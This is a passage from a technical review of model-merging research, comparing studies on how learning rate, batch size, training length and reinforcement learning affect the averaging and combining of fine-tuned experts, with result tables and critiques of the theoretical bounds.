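Horoi and colleagues kept the peak learning rate fixed and varied the length of training. Three other papers varied the rate, and their results conflict. Zhang and colleagues found that merging improves as the rate rises to a moderate value and gets worse beyond that, and *CABS+* reports the same pattern. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, found that merges only got worse as the rate rose.

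### Learning rate, batch size and noise

Zhang and colleagues start from the noise that random batches add to each training step. A larger batch averages out more of it, and a larger learning rate amplifies what is left. Many optimizers also use momentum, which makes each step continue part of the previous one, so the noise from one batch carries over into later steps. Zhang and colleagues combine the three settings into an effective noise scale:

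S = η / (B(1 − μ))

where B is the batch size and μ is the momentum, a number between 0 and 1. With a rate of 0.1, a batch of 128 and a momentum of 0.9,

S = 0.1 / (128 × 0.1) ≈ 0.0078

A learning rate of 0.0125 with a batch size of 16 gives the same value. The full definition also includes how much the gradients vary between examples, which depends on the data and on how strongly the training distorts the images. Zhang and colleagues treat this variation as constant when they compare runs on the same data.

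They tested the idea with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which they trained from random weights at a constant learning rate and saved at intervals. From each saved version, they trained two copies with different random seeds while lowering the rate, then averaged their weights. Higher learning rates reduced the merging gain with a batch size of 16 but increased it with a batch size of 128 or 256. When they plotted the gain against S, the curves for different batch sizes lined up, and the gain rose to a peak and then fell as S increased. A DenseNet-121 trained on TinyImageNet showed the same pattern over 1,220 merges.

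Changing one setting at a time also had clear effects:

| Setting | Median gain with more noise | Median gain with less noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate, 0.2 against 0.01 | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Batch size, 16 against 256 | 1.0 point | Almost none |
| Momentum, 0.9 against lower values or none | 1.0 point | 0.2 points |

In the first row, the single models scored about 75% at both rates, so the higher rate improved the merge without improving the models that went into it. A recommended learning rate is incomplete without a batch size, because the same rate can be too low with one batch size and too high with another.

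The formula comes from an analysis of ordinary gradient descent. Most fine-tuning uses Adam, which rescales each weight's step, so S does not strictly apply there. Zhang and colleagues varied only the learning rate in their experiments with CLIP.

### Gain and accuracy favour different rates

They fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on FMoW, a set of satellite images labelled by land or building use, with AdamW at seven peak learning rates from 1e-6 to 1e-4. Training lasted 20 epochs at rates of 1e-5 and above, and up to 100 epochs at lower rates, so that the training loss came close to zero in every run. They trained three copies at each rate and averaged each pair.

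The merging gain rose almost linearly with the learning rate (r = 0.981) and was four times larger at 1e-4 than at 1e-6. But the models trained at 1e-4 performed worst individually, and the best merged model came from those trained at 3e-5. Wortsman and colleagues had found the same trade-off in their model soups on the shifted datasets, where merging gave a larger gain at 3e-5 but 1e-5 produced the better soup.

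Although the low-rate models trained for longer, they probably still stayed closer to θ₀. Adam limits how far each step can move a weight, so 100 epochs at 1e-6 can move it only a twentieth as far as 20 epochs at 1e-4. These models had learned the task and probably stayed close to θ₀. Under the basin argument, this should help averaging, but they gained less from it.

The gain at 1e-4 is also surprising because Wortsman and colleagues found a high barrier between CLIP models trained at that rate. There can't be a barrier at the midpoint between two models if their average is better than both. Wortsman and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model and a different dataset, ImageNet, so the learning rate at which barriers appear evidently varies even within the CLIP family.

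### Why noise might help

Zhang and colleagues attribute the merging gain to differences between the models' features. They compared the last hidden layer of the two ResNet-18 copies using centered kernel alignment, the similarity score that Neyshabur and colleagues had used. As the learning rate rose, the copies' features became less alike and the merging gain grew. In their explanation, low-noise runs learn nearly the same features, so averaging them helps little. Noisier runs learn different features that can complement each other, until the noise becomes strong enough to make training unstable.

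This agrees with Wortsman and colleagues' finding that averaging helps more when the task vectors point in different directions. But diversity alone can't be enough, because Sadrtdinov and colleagues averaged the weights of fine-tuned models with diverse predictions, and the result was no better than a single model.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests a simpler cause. They averaged several late checkpoints within each run before merging the two runs. Merging then improved accuracy less than it had without this step, but the final accuracy was about the same as that of an ordinary merge. Part of the benefit of merging noisy runs may therefore come from canceling the noise in each run. A run at a high learning rate may end on one side of a wide low-loss region, and averaging it with other points, from the same run or another, moves it toward the middle.

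Flatter minima seem a less likely explanation. Zhang and colleagues measured the eight largest curvatures around their solutions and found that the high-rate solutions were sharper, although in theory a high rate can rule out sharp minima. They lowered the rate at the end of training, which may have let the networks settle into sharper minima.

In their maps of the loss, the dip that averaging depends on appeared between two copies only when they were trained with an intermediate amount of noise. The loss between copies was flat when they were trained with little noise or a lot.

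### Two different tasks

These results all come from models trained on the same task. To test task vectors from different tasks, Zhang and colleagues merged a CLIP expert on FMoW with one on RESISC45, a set of aerial photographs of 45 kinds of scene. They measured what share of each expert's accuracy the merged model kept, on average.

The best merges again came from experts trained at 3e-5. They kept 85.9% of the experts' accuracy with task arithmetic and 88.0% with TIES. When the two experts had different learning rates, those trained at 1e-4 combined worst with the others. Task vector length may partly explain this, since a higher rate generally gives a longer vector, and *DisTaC* found that one unusually long vector can spoil a merge.

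Because this measure divides by the experts' accuracy, weaker experts alone don't explain why the low-rate merges scored worse. Those merges lost a larger share of their experts' accuracy, which is the opposite of what one would expect if smaller weight changes always interfered less.

The results call for caution because both tasks use images taken from above, and related tasks like these may benefit from each other's features in a way that traffic signs and handwritten digits would not. The training lengths were also chosen less carefully than in the first CLIP experiment. Zhang and colleagues gave the RESISC45 experts 20 epochs at every rate, even at 1e-6, where the FMoW experts had needed 100, so some of the low-rate RESISC45 experts may not have finished learning.

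In a three-task test that added CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues merged experts with TIES. At scaling coefficients below 0.5, experts trained at higher learning rates gave the best results, but above 0.5, merges of these experts became unstable. An experimenter who used one fixed coefficient for every learning rate could therefore conclude that high rates help or hurt merging, depending on the coefficient.

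The effect of the learning rate also depends on the starting model. A higher learning rate made merging less sensitive to the coefficient when a ConvNeXt network pre-trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, but more sensitive when the shared starting model had been trained on CIFAR-10 itself.

### A bound that favours low rates

Li and colleagues approach the question through stability, meaning how little a model changes when one training example is replaced by another. If replacing one example changes the weights a lot, the model depends heavily on its particular training examples and is likely to do worse on new data.

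They bound the merged model's excess error, which is its loss on new data minus the lowest loss achievable on the training data. The part of the bound that comes from stability is

8(L + 1) η² Σ λᵢKᵢ(σᵢ² + 3bᵢζᵢ²) / nᵢ

The sum runs over the tasks. For task i, Kᵢ is the number of training steps, bᵢ the batch size, nᵢ the number of training examples and σᵢ² the gradient noise. ζᵢ² measures how much the task's gradient differs from the average over all tasks, and L is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss.

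Doubling the learning rate quadruples this penalty, while doubling the number of steps only doubles it. Halving the rate and training for twice as long therefore halves the penalty. The random drift in the earlier two-weight example follows the same rule, so both calculations favour training for longer at a lower rate, if their assumptions about the noise hold.

However, we cannot use the bound to find the best learning rate. The remaining terms describe how well training has minimised the loss. Li and colleagues derive them for a rate fixed at √(N/K), where N is the number of tasks and K the average number of steps, so η no longer appears in them. If we lower η in the penalty alone, the bound keeps improving until η reaches zero, where the experts learn nothing.

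The two parts of the bound also need conditions that are hard to satisfy together. The stability part assumes that η is at most 1/(8KL). With eight tasks and 4,000 steps, √(N/K) is about 0.045, and both conditions hold only if L is below about 0.0007. The loss would then have almost no curvature, much less than one would expect in a real network.

When all experts train for the same number of steps, K, one of the remaining terms is proportional to K − 1 and so grows with training. This conflicts with the idea that more steps reduce the remaining terms, which would create a trade-off between learning the task and staying stable. The bound also requires the scaling coefficients to sum to 1, so it covers averages of task vectors but not their full sum.

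Li and colleagues also argue that TIES and DARE always tighten the bound, because they remove conflicting or small weight changes. But a tighter bound does not guarantee a better model. For example, in a *CABS+* test with four experts based on the language model RoBERTa, TIES reached 77.4%, while plain task arithmetic reached 79.6%.

### The ResNet and CLIP sweeps

The experiments deserve more weight than the bound. Li and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 with ordinary gradient descent on 20 image tasks, including flowers, food, house numbers and tissue samples. They trained for 4,000 steps with a batch size of 256, at learning rates of 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. For each setting, they drew 15 random groups of tasks, averaged the experts in each group and tested each merged model on all the tasks in its group. They also fine-tuned CLIP with Adam on eight tasks at 5e-6,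 1e-5 and 2e-5, and combined the experts with four merging methods.

Merged ResNets and merged CLIP models both got worse as the learning rate rose. At a rate of 0.01, every merge of ResNet-18 experts collapsed. Li and colleagues conclude that a small learning rate is an "absolute algorithmic prerequisite" for successful merging.

The collapse is good evidence that a rate can be too high, but 0.01 is not an extreme rate for a ResNet. Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 at 0.02 and generally found no barrier between two copies trained on the same task. Averaging experts from several unrelated tasks evidently fails much more easily. Part of the problem may also be specific to ResNets, which store running statistics of their activations. After averaging, those statistics may no longer match the merged network's activations, even if the experts share a basin.

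The collapse also shows that there is no single effective noise scale S above which merging fails, though S may predict how runs compare within one experiment. Li and colleagues' rate of 0.01 and batch of 256 give S ≈ 0.0004 even if they used a momentum of 0.9, which is 40 times lower than the noise scale at which Zhang and colleagues' ResNet-18 copies gained 1.2 points on CIFAR-100.

Li and colleagues did not test learning rates below their default of 0.001 on ResNets, so a lower rate might have given better or worse merges. At 0.001, some experts were weak, such as the ResNet-50 that recognised 57.7% of car models. Their training may not have finished, in which case the low rate gave the best merges despite the incomplete training.

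They also found that more training data improved the merges and that merging more tasks made them worse. With ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, merged accuracy rose and then fell as training went from 1,000 to 4,000 steps. Larger batches improved merged accuracy according to the main discussion, but one figure caption describes accuracy as falling. That improvement seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose gains from merging were higher with small batches. But when the number of steps is fixed, larger batches give each expert more examples, so the experts themselves may have improved, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured only how much merging added.

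### Does overlap explain the best rate?

*CABS+* mainly presents a merging method, but it also includes two short sweeps, one over the learning rate and one over the number of epochs. For each setting, it reports the merged model's average accuracy and the parameter overlap, which is the extent to which different experts change the same weights. Most of the merges used plain task arithmetic.

| Setting varied | Value | Parameter overlap | Merged accuracy |
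|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1e-6 | 85.3% | 79.15% |
| Learning rate | 5e-6 | 72.1% | 80.22% |
| Learning rate | 1e-5 | 58.6% | 81.05% |
| Learning rate | 2e-5 | 45.4% | 81.30% |
| Learning rate | 5e-5 | 31.9% | 80.67% |
| Epochs | 1 | 42.5% | 80.11% |
| Epochs | 3 | 46.8% | 81.30% |
| Epochs | 5 | 44.1% | 81.12% |
| Epochs | 10 | 38.2% | 80.45% |

The overlap between the weights the experts changed fell steadily as the learning rate rose. *CABS+* suggests that low rates keep the experts close to the features they share from pre-training, so they change many of the same weights, and that this much overlap causes interference. At higher rates, the experts change different weights, but above 2e-5, according to *CABS+*, they become too specialised and lose useful shared knowledge.

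The epoch sweep does not fit this explanation well. Its best merge came from the experts with the highest overlap, and *CABS+* treats that overlap as a sign of shared features that help merging. If overlap hurts merging in one sweep and helps it in the other, it explains neither result without a way to distinguish harmful overlap from helpful overlap.

The two sweeps together suggest that overlap does not determine accuracy. Experts trained for one epoch and for five epochs had almost the same overlap, but their merges differed by a full point. The experts trained at 1e-6 and those trained for one epoch had very different overlaps, 85.3% and 42.5%, but both had little opportunity to learn and both merged poorly. Horoi and colleagues had also found that merges got worse with long training while overlap hardly changed.

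Undertraining therefore more naturally explains the poor result at 1e-6, but it cannot explain why accuracy fell again at 5e-5. That drop is only 0.63 points, and accuracy varies by 2.15 points across the whole learning-rate sweep. The scaling coefficient alone could cause a difference of this size. In *αTransfer* (2026), tuning the coefficient raised the accuracy of merged CLIP ViT-L/14 models from 72.9%, with simple averaging, to 76.0%. If the *CABS+* merges used the same coefficient at every rate, it may have suited the task vectors from 2e-5 better than the longer ones from 5e-5.

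### Comparing the sweeps

The experiments differ in almost everything that could affect the best learning rate. *CABS+* gives the model and training details of its sweeps only in a supplement.

| Sweep | Models merged | Optimizer | Learning rates | Training length | Trained to convergence? | Measure of success | Best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Pairs of ResNet-18, one task | SGD | Several, including 0.01 and 0.2 | Long shared run, then 30 epochs each | Yes | Gain | 0.2 better than 0.01 |
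| Zhang and colleagues, FMoW | Pairs of CLIP ViT-B/16, one task | AdamW | 1e-6 to 1e-4 | 20 to 100 epochs | Yes | Gain and merged accuracy | 1e-4 for gain, 3e-5 for accuracy |
| Zhang and colleagues, two tasks | CLIP ViT-B/16 | AdamW | 1e-6 to 1e-4 | 20 to 100 epochs on FMoW, 20 on RESISC45 | Uncertain for RESISC45 at low rates | Share of experts' accuracy kept | 3e-5 |
| Li and colleagues, ResNets | Groups from 20 tasks | SGD | 0.001 to 0.01 | 4,000 steps | No, fixed length | Merged accuracy and loss | 0.001, the lowest tried |
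| Li and colleagues, CLIP | Eight tasks | Adam | 5e-6 to 2e-5 | Fixed number of steps | No, fixed length | Merged accuracy and loss | 5e-6, the lowest tried |
| *CABS+* | Not in main text | Not in main text | 1e-6 to 5e-5 | Not in main text | Not in main text | Merged accuracy | 2e-5 |

"Higher is better" and "moderate is best" conflict because they rely on different measures. Both are true of the same models in the FMoW experiment, where the gain from averaging was largest at a learning rate of 1e-4 and merged accuracy was highest at 3e-5. Accuracy is the more relevant measure for someone who wants a good merged model, while the gain is more useful for understanding what averaging adds.

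The range of rates tested could explain why the ResNet sweep shows only a decline. If merged accuracy peaks at or below 0.001, it will only fall as the rate rises above that value. The *CABS+* sweep would look similar if it had included only 2e-5 and 5e-5. The absolute rates in the two ResNet experiments also aren't comparable, because Zhang and colleagues' copies shared most of their training and never changed task.

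Undertraining helps explain the poor results at the lowest learning rates in the *CABS+* sweep, and perhaps some of those in the two-task experiment. It does not explain why low rates did worse on FMoW, where every model had fitted its training data. It also cannot explain Li and colleagues' results, because undertraining should have hurt their low-rate experts most, yet those experts gave the best merges.

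The disagreement over CLIP is harder to resolve. Li and colleagues found that merges got worse as the learning rate rose from 5e-6 to 2e-5, a range in which *CABS+* found an improvement. Zhang and colleagues' best rate, 3e-5, is higher than any Li and colleagues tried with CLIP. These experiments used similar optimizers and all measured the quality of the merged model, so neither the measure nor the range of rates explains the disagreement.

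The number of tasks may be the most important remaining difference. Zhang and colleagues merged two related experts, whereas Li and colleagues merged eight. In the quadratic approximation, interference on one task depends on the sum of all the other task vectors. If those vectors have equal length and are roughly at right angles, and the curvature is similar in all directions, seven of them cause seven times as much excess loss as one. The learning rate above which the harm from longer vectors outweighs the benefit of better-trained experts would then be lower with eight experts than with two.

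The scaling coefficient is another possible explanation, since Zhang and colleagues' three-task test showed that it can reverse the ranking of learning rates. It explains the ResNet results less convincingly, because those merges used plain averaging, which gives each task vector a small coefficient and should favour longer vectors, if anything. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by merging two, four and eight CLIP tasks, tuning the coefficient separately at each learning rate, and training all experts to the same loss.

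### The weak and strong forms of the claim

The weak form, that experts merge poorly above some learning rate even if each still looks acceptable, is consistent with all the sweeps that combined different tasks. The two-task CLIP experiment supports it best. Experts trained at 1e-4 combined badly even after adjusting for their own accuracy, which agrees with what Ilharco and colleagues saw in 2022. The ResNet-18 merges collapsed more dramatically, but merged accuracy alone does not separate interference from damage to the experts. The decline in *CABS+* is small and has the same problem.

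The FMoW experiment, which has the most careful treatment of undertraining among the six, contradicts the strong form of the claim, that merging keeps improving as the learning rate falls. The two-task experiment and *CABS+* also contradict it, though undertrained experts may have contributed to both results. Only Li and colleagues' sweeps are consistent with it, and each tested just three rates. The lowest rate for CLIP was 5e-6, so that sweep does not show whether 1e-6 would have been better.

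None of the sweeps that combined different tasks tested whether the experts had left the pre-training basin. Zhang and colleagues' maps, made from models trained on a single task, show that the gain from averaging can disappear at high noise while the path between the models stays flat. A fall in merged accuracy at a high learning rate is therefore not by itself evidence that the experts have crossed a loss barrier.

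## 2025–2026: large language models, reinforcement learning and rival explanations

Besides varying the learning rate, researchers have measured how much change a large language model's weights can tolerate, merged models trained by reinforcement learning, and looked for properties that predict which merges succeed.

### Random changes to the weights

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, moved the weights of several language models in random directions to see when the models lost their abilities. They added a random number to each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with a small standard deviation α. At α = 0.001, a typical weight moves by about 0.001. They scored each altered model on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety (refusing harmful requests).

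Qwen2.5-7B's scores stayed at 76% on general knowledge and 84% on mathematics until α reached about 0.0015. Its coding score fell from 88% at α = 0 to 80% at 0.003, 45% at 0.005 and zero at 0.006. Different random directions gave nearly the same results. Chen and colleagues call the region where scores stay flat a basin. Across six Qwen2.5 models, the basin grew with model size, and the smallest model, with 0.5 billion weights, hardly had one.

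Chen and colleagues distinguish a wide basin for basic abilities, which they attribute to pre-training, from narrower basins for specific abilities such as coding, which they attribute to later training. The basin for safety was as wide as the one for general knowledge in Llama and Qwen, but much narrower in Mistral. They tested only models that had already been through both stages, so the link between stages and basins is their interpretation.

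The flatness also depends on the scoring. They marked each answer right or wrong, so a model can become less confident in a right answer without lowering its score. When they scored by likelihood instead, the landscape was smooth, with no flat floor. They argue that right-or-wrong scoring doesn't fully explain the flatness, because inside the basin the models often reworded their solutions and still reached the correct answer.

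Random perturbations show how one model responds in a typical direction, whereas linear mode connectivity tests follow the line between two particular trained models, so they describe different kinds of basin. The size of the flat region is encouraging for merging, because Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically changes a language model's weights by no more than about 0.002. But task vectors are not typical directions. In Ilharco and colleagues' subtraction test on CLIP, they did far more damage than random vectors of the same length.

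Chen and colleagues found an extreme case of this by searching for the direction that damages a model most, with the same length as the random directions. Every ability collapsed at the smallest step they tried.

Fine-tuning directions fell in between. The step from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version behaved much like a random direction. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave a narrower and sharper basin. Safety collapsed quickly along the task vector from ten steps of fine-tuning on harmful requests, but other abilities survived.

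### A guarantee that covers very short distances

Chen and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the ability that remains after any fine-tuning. Let s(θ) be the average score of a model with weights θ after adding random noise of standard deviation σ to every weight. Then

s(θ₀ + τ) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(s(θ₀)) − ‖τ‖/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The bound requires only that scores lie between 0 and 1, and it holds for every direction, including the worst one. To be useful, it also needs the original model to keep a high score under the noise. And it covers the fine-tuned model with noise added, so it does not directly guarantee anything about the model people would actually use.

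For Qwen2.5-7B on safety, s(θ₀) is at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The bound then guarantees a score of at least 61% after a displacement of 0.003, but only 2% after a displacement of 0.01. Displacement is measured over all the weights together, so moving each of seven billion weights by one millionth already gives a displacement of about 0.08. The noise has a length of about 250. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing about ordinary fine-tuning, let alone about adding several task vectors. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose.

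### Does longer pre-training make a model more fragile?

In a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, Chen and colleagues saw the basin widen throughout pre-training. They suggest pre-training may be worth continuing after the loss has nearly stopped improving, because the model could still be getting more robust to fine-tuning.

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, reached the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B from different points in pre-training, choosing the best learning rate for each. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens (word pieces) was better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, but after instruction tuning it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on standard benchmarks. They found no reversal in a 7B model pre-trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

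The OLMo versions came from a single run with a falling learning rate, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore pre-trained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The more tokens a model had seen, the more the noise raised its perplexity. The same was true of fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate, and higher rates raised perplexity more.

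They explain this with a two-layer network without non-linear functions, which learns features one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s². But it also makes noise more costly, because each layer amplifies the noise in the other. If each layer has d × d weights and the noise has standard deviation γ, learning the feature changes the loss of the noisy network by about

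2dγ²s − s²

With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, a feature of strength 1 lowers the noisy network's loss by 0.5, but a feature of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Late pre-training adds mostly weak features, so further pre-training eventually raises the noisy network's loss while still lowering the loss of the network without noise.

Larger models tolerated more change in both papers, so the evidence on size agrees as far as it goes. The results on longer pre-training conflict, but the papers mostly measured different stages of it. Chen and colleagues' GPT-2 run used about 160 tokens per weight. Springer and colleagues' main small model has 30 million weights, so their range runs from about 130 to 4,300 tokens per weight, and OLMo-1B was above 2,000 when longer pre-training began to cause problems. A basin could widen early in pre-training and narrow later. The papers also used different measures, and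 perplexity can get worse while every answer stays right.

Neither group merged any models. Qin and colleagues found that more pre-training removed the barriers between fine-tuned copies, so pre-training could make copies easier to connect even as it makes each one more sensitive. The results from Springer and colleagues suggest that a learning rate that is safe for one checkpoint may be too high for a later checkpoint of the same model. Lowering the rate delayed the damage in their experiments, but the models learned the new task less well.

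### Larger models seem to merge better

*CABS+* compares merges at three model sizes and reports how far each merged model's score is from the average score of its experts:

| | 7B models | 13B models | 70B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of the experts | 85.10 | 87.50 | 90.20 |
| Score of the merged model | 84.20 | 87.45 | 91.35 |
| Relative difference | −1.06% | −0.06% | +1.28% |

The explanation in *CABS+* is that larger models have more redundant weights and can store different tasks in more separate directions. This fits the wider basins that Chen and colleagues found in larger models, and the smaller gap between ordinary and linearised fine-tuning in larger CLIP models.

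Three sizes are limited evidence, and the main text does not name the models or tasks behind these figures. The larger models' experts were also better to begin with. If the pre-trained models were better too, size may have helped because fine-tuning had less to add.

### Sparse updates that merge badly

If small changes combine well, models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards should be easy to merge, because this method tends to change far fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. With verifiable rewards, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for example by comparing the final number or running the code. Training then makes the answers that pass more likely.

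Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, confirmed this on published models. They counted a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. Among experts based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, reinforcement learning left 47% to 86% of the weights unchanged, compared with 3% and 22% for two supervised experts. The models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001, so many smaller changes probably disappeared in rounding.

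They then merged pairs of these experts and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the harder MATH. The table shows the results of plain averaging. The model all these experts started from scored 85.97% on GSM8K and 71.48% on MATH.

| Pair of 7B experts | GSM8K: mean of experts | GSM8K: merged | MATH: mean of experts | MATH: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-RL and Oat-Zero (reinforcement) | 89.07% | 82.41% | 76.30% | 63.02% |
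| MATH-RL and GPG (reinforcement) | 85.78% | 83.01% | 75.05% | 63.34% |
| Oat-Zero and GPG (reinforcement) | 87.52% | 78.39% | 78.81% | 60.84% |
| Aryabhata and Satori (supervised) | 86.48% | 94.16% | 58.53% | 71.92% |

Task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and RAM (a method designed for reinforcement learning) also scored below the experts' mean on both tests for every reinforcement-learning pair. The largest drop was 32 points, with task arithmetic on MATH. The supervised pair improved with all four methods tried on it.

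The supervised gain on MATH mostly recovered accuracy lost during fine-tuning, since one of the two experts had fallen to 45.54%, far below the starting model. The contrast between supervised and reinforcement-learning experts is also weaker in smaller models. At 1.5B parameters, task arithmetic raised GSM8K scores for two of the three reinforcement-learning pairs, and the supervised pair lost accuracy on MATH with every merging method.

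Wu and colleagues argue that separate reinforcement-learning runs follow different "shortcuts" through weight space, and that merging disrupts them. They point out that the experts' weight changes are nearly at right angles to each other in every layer. The angles alone can't explain the disruption, because the CLIP task vectors that Ilharco and colleagues added successfully were also nearly at right angles.

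Their second piece of evidence comes from the models' internal activations on GSM8K questions. In a two-dimensional projection, the activations of an average of two supervised models lay on a dense band connecting those of the two original models, while the activations of an average of two reinforcement-learning models lay in an unstable region between denser ones. This fits their explanation, but the comparison covers only one pair of each kind.

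Sparsity may not be the cause either. GPG, the reinforcement-learning expert with the most changed weights, was in both the pair that lost least on GSM8K and the pair that lost most. Different groups trained these models with different data and settings, so they differed in more than the type of training.

### Is small displacement enough?

Wu and colleagues did not report the length of the task vectors, so their experiment does not directly test displacement. A vector with few nonzero entries can still be long if those entries are large.

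The averages indirectly test whether distance from θ₀ explains accuracy. The average of two experts cannot be further from θ₀ than the more distant expert. If the two task vectors have equal length and are at right angles, the average is about 29% closer to θ₀ than either expert. Yet on MATH, every average of two reinforcement-learning experts scored lower than both experts and lower than θ₀, so distance from θ₀ alone can't explain their accuracy. Short enough task vectors must still merge well, because the merged model approaches θ₀ as they shrink to zero, but how short they need to be must depend on their direction.

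The second-order argument predicts this when the curvature is high along the combined direction. Wu and colleagues' merging method, SAR-Merging, supports that reading. Where two experts change a weight in opposite directions, it keeps the change from the expert whose output is more sensitive to that weight. It also randomly drops some of the small changes that only one expert made and enlarges the rest to compensate. For MATH-RL and Oat-Zero, it reached 70.78% on MATH, compared with 63.52% without the sensitivity rule. Even so, none of its three 7B merges matched the starting model on MATH.

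Some of the losses may also come from how the test extracts answers. A coding expert in another of their merges scored 57.32% on MATH but 4.76% on the easier GSM8K, which suggests that the checker often failed to find its answers. If merging disrupted the answer format in a similar way, the scores would overstate the loss of mathematical ability.

### What the pre-trained model already knows

In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) asked why merging harms some experts more than others trained in the same way. They merged each expert with many random groups of other experts and defined its mergeability as its average score on its own task across these merges.

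Their first experiment used LoRA to correct single facts. They gave Llama-3.2-3B 1,931 multiple-choice questions about people, places and other entities, and it answered 1,107 correctly. For each of the other 824, they trained a separate LoRA update on the Wikipedia page about the entity, and 639 of the answers became correct. They merged these updates with KnOTS, which aligns LoRA updates before combining them.

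Merging preserved updates best when the original model had given the correct option almost as much probability as its first choice. The length of an update was almost unrelated to how well merging preserved it, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

That is weak evidence against displacement, because the updates hardly differed in length. The average length for each level of mergeability was between 14.67 and 15.28, a range of about 4%. The experiment can't show what happens when a higher learning rate makes an update five times longer, as *DisTaC* found with CLIP.

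The second experiment used 81 published LoRA experts for Mistral-7B, each at least 99% accurate on its own task. Mergeability was higher for tasks on which the original model was already more accurate. Part of this relation comes from the measure itself, because a merge that erased everything an expert had learned would still have the original model's accuracy. The first experiment avoids this problem because it used only questions the original model got wrong.

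Lengths varied more in the second experiment. The experts that merged worst had an average length of 1.15, while the other groups averaged between 0.57 and 0.73. This fits the weak form of the claim better than the strong form, because unusually long updates merged badly, but among the other groups shorter updates did not consistently merge better.

Prior knowledge and displacement are partly compatible explanations. If the pre-trained model is already close to the right answer, a small change in its output is enough to correct it, and the correction may persist even after merging weakens the update. But the experts here had learned their tasks and still differed in how well they merged, so a low learning rate can't make up for everything the pre-trained model lacks.

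### Gradients as a predictor

*Demystifying Mergeability* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that described cross-task linearity, disputes the idea that mergeability is a property of an individual expert. Rahamim and colleagues had found that their most mergeable updates stayed accurate whichever group of updates they were merged with, but they tested this only on LoRA updates and mainly with one merging method.

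Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on 20 image tasks at a learning rate of 1e-5 and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. For each pair, they computed 28 measures before merging, such as the distance between the task vectors and the similarity of the experts' activations. They fitted a weighted sum of these measures to predict what share of the experts' accuracy the merged model would keep. To test the predictions, they left out all pairs involving one task, fitted the sum on the rest, and repeated this for every task.

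The correlation between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.45 to 0.70, depending on the merging method and the CLIP model, which means the measures accounted for roughly a fifth to a half of the variation. The most useful measures differed between methods, so a pair that suits one method may not suit another.

The strongest predictor overall was the distance between the two experts' gradients on a small set of images, with closer gradients predicting a better merge. Removing all gradient measures lowered the average correlation by 0.15 for ViT-B/16 and 0.13 for ViT-B/32. Pairs with more similar task vectors also merged better, but removing all measures of task-vector length, distance and angle lowered the correlation by only about 0.01, so the experts' positions in weight space evidently add little once the gradients are known.

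This compares experts trained at a single learning rate, so it doesn't rule out a larger role for distance when the rate varies. The distance between two task vectors also differs from displacement from θ₀, since two experts can be close to each other but both far from θ₀.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the finding could improve fine-tuning by adding a penalty on the squared size of the gradient to the training loss. They expected smaller gradients to produce smaller steps, which would keep the experts closer to θ₀ and to each other's gradients. The table shows the share of the experts' accuracy that the merged ViT-B/16 models kept, averaged over all 190 pairs.

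| Merging method | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 91.02% | 91.74% | +0.72 |
| DARE | 95.63% | 96.28% | +0.65 |
| Task singular vectors | 98.18% | 98.57% | +0.39 |
| Plain averaging | 95.86% | 96.25% | +0.39 |
| TIES | 84.15% | 84.04% | −0.11 |
| Average | 92.97% | 93.38% | +0.41 |

Zhou and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and the effect is small. The share can also rise if the penalised experts have learned less and so have less to lose. Switching from task arithmetic to task singular vectors, which separates overlapping directions before merging, helped about ten times as much as adding the penalty to task arithmetic.

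Which models are merged may matter more than either change. In *CABS+*, merging two models that judge whether two sentences or questions mean the same thing gave a score 0.73% above the experts' average, while merging an instruction-following model with a mathematics model gave a score 14.06% below it. Even when both models judged whether a text is positive or negative, merging those trained on film and business reviews gained 0.38%, while merging those trained on film reviews and financial news lost 7.32%.
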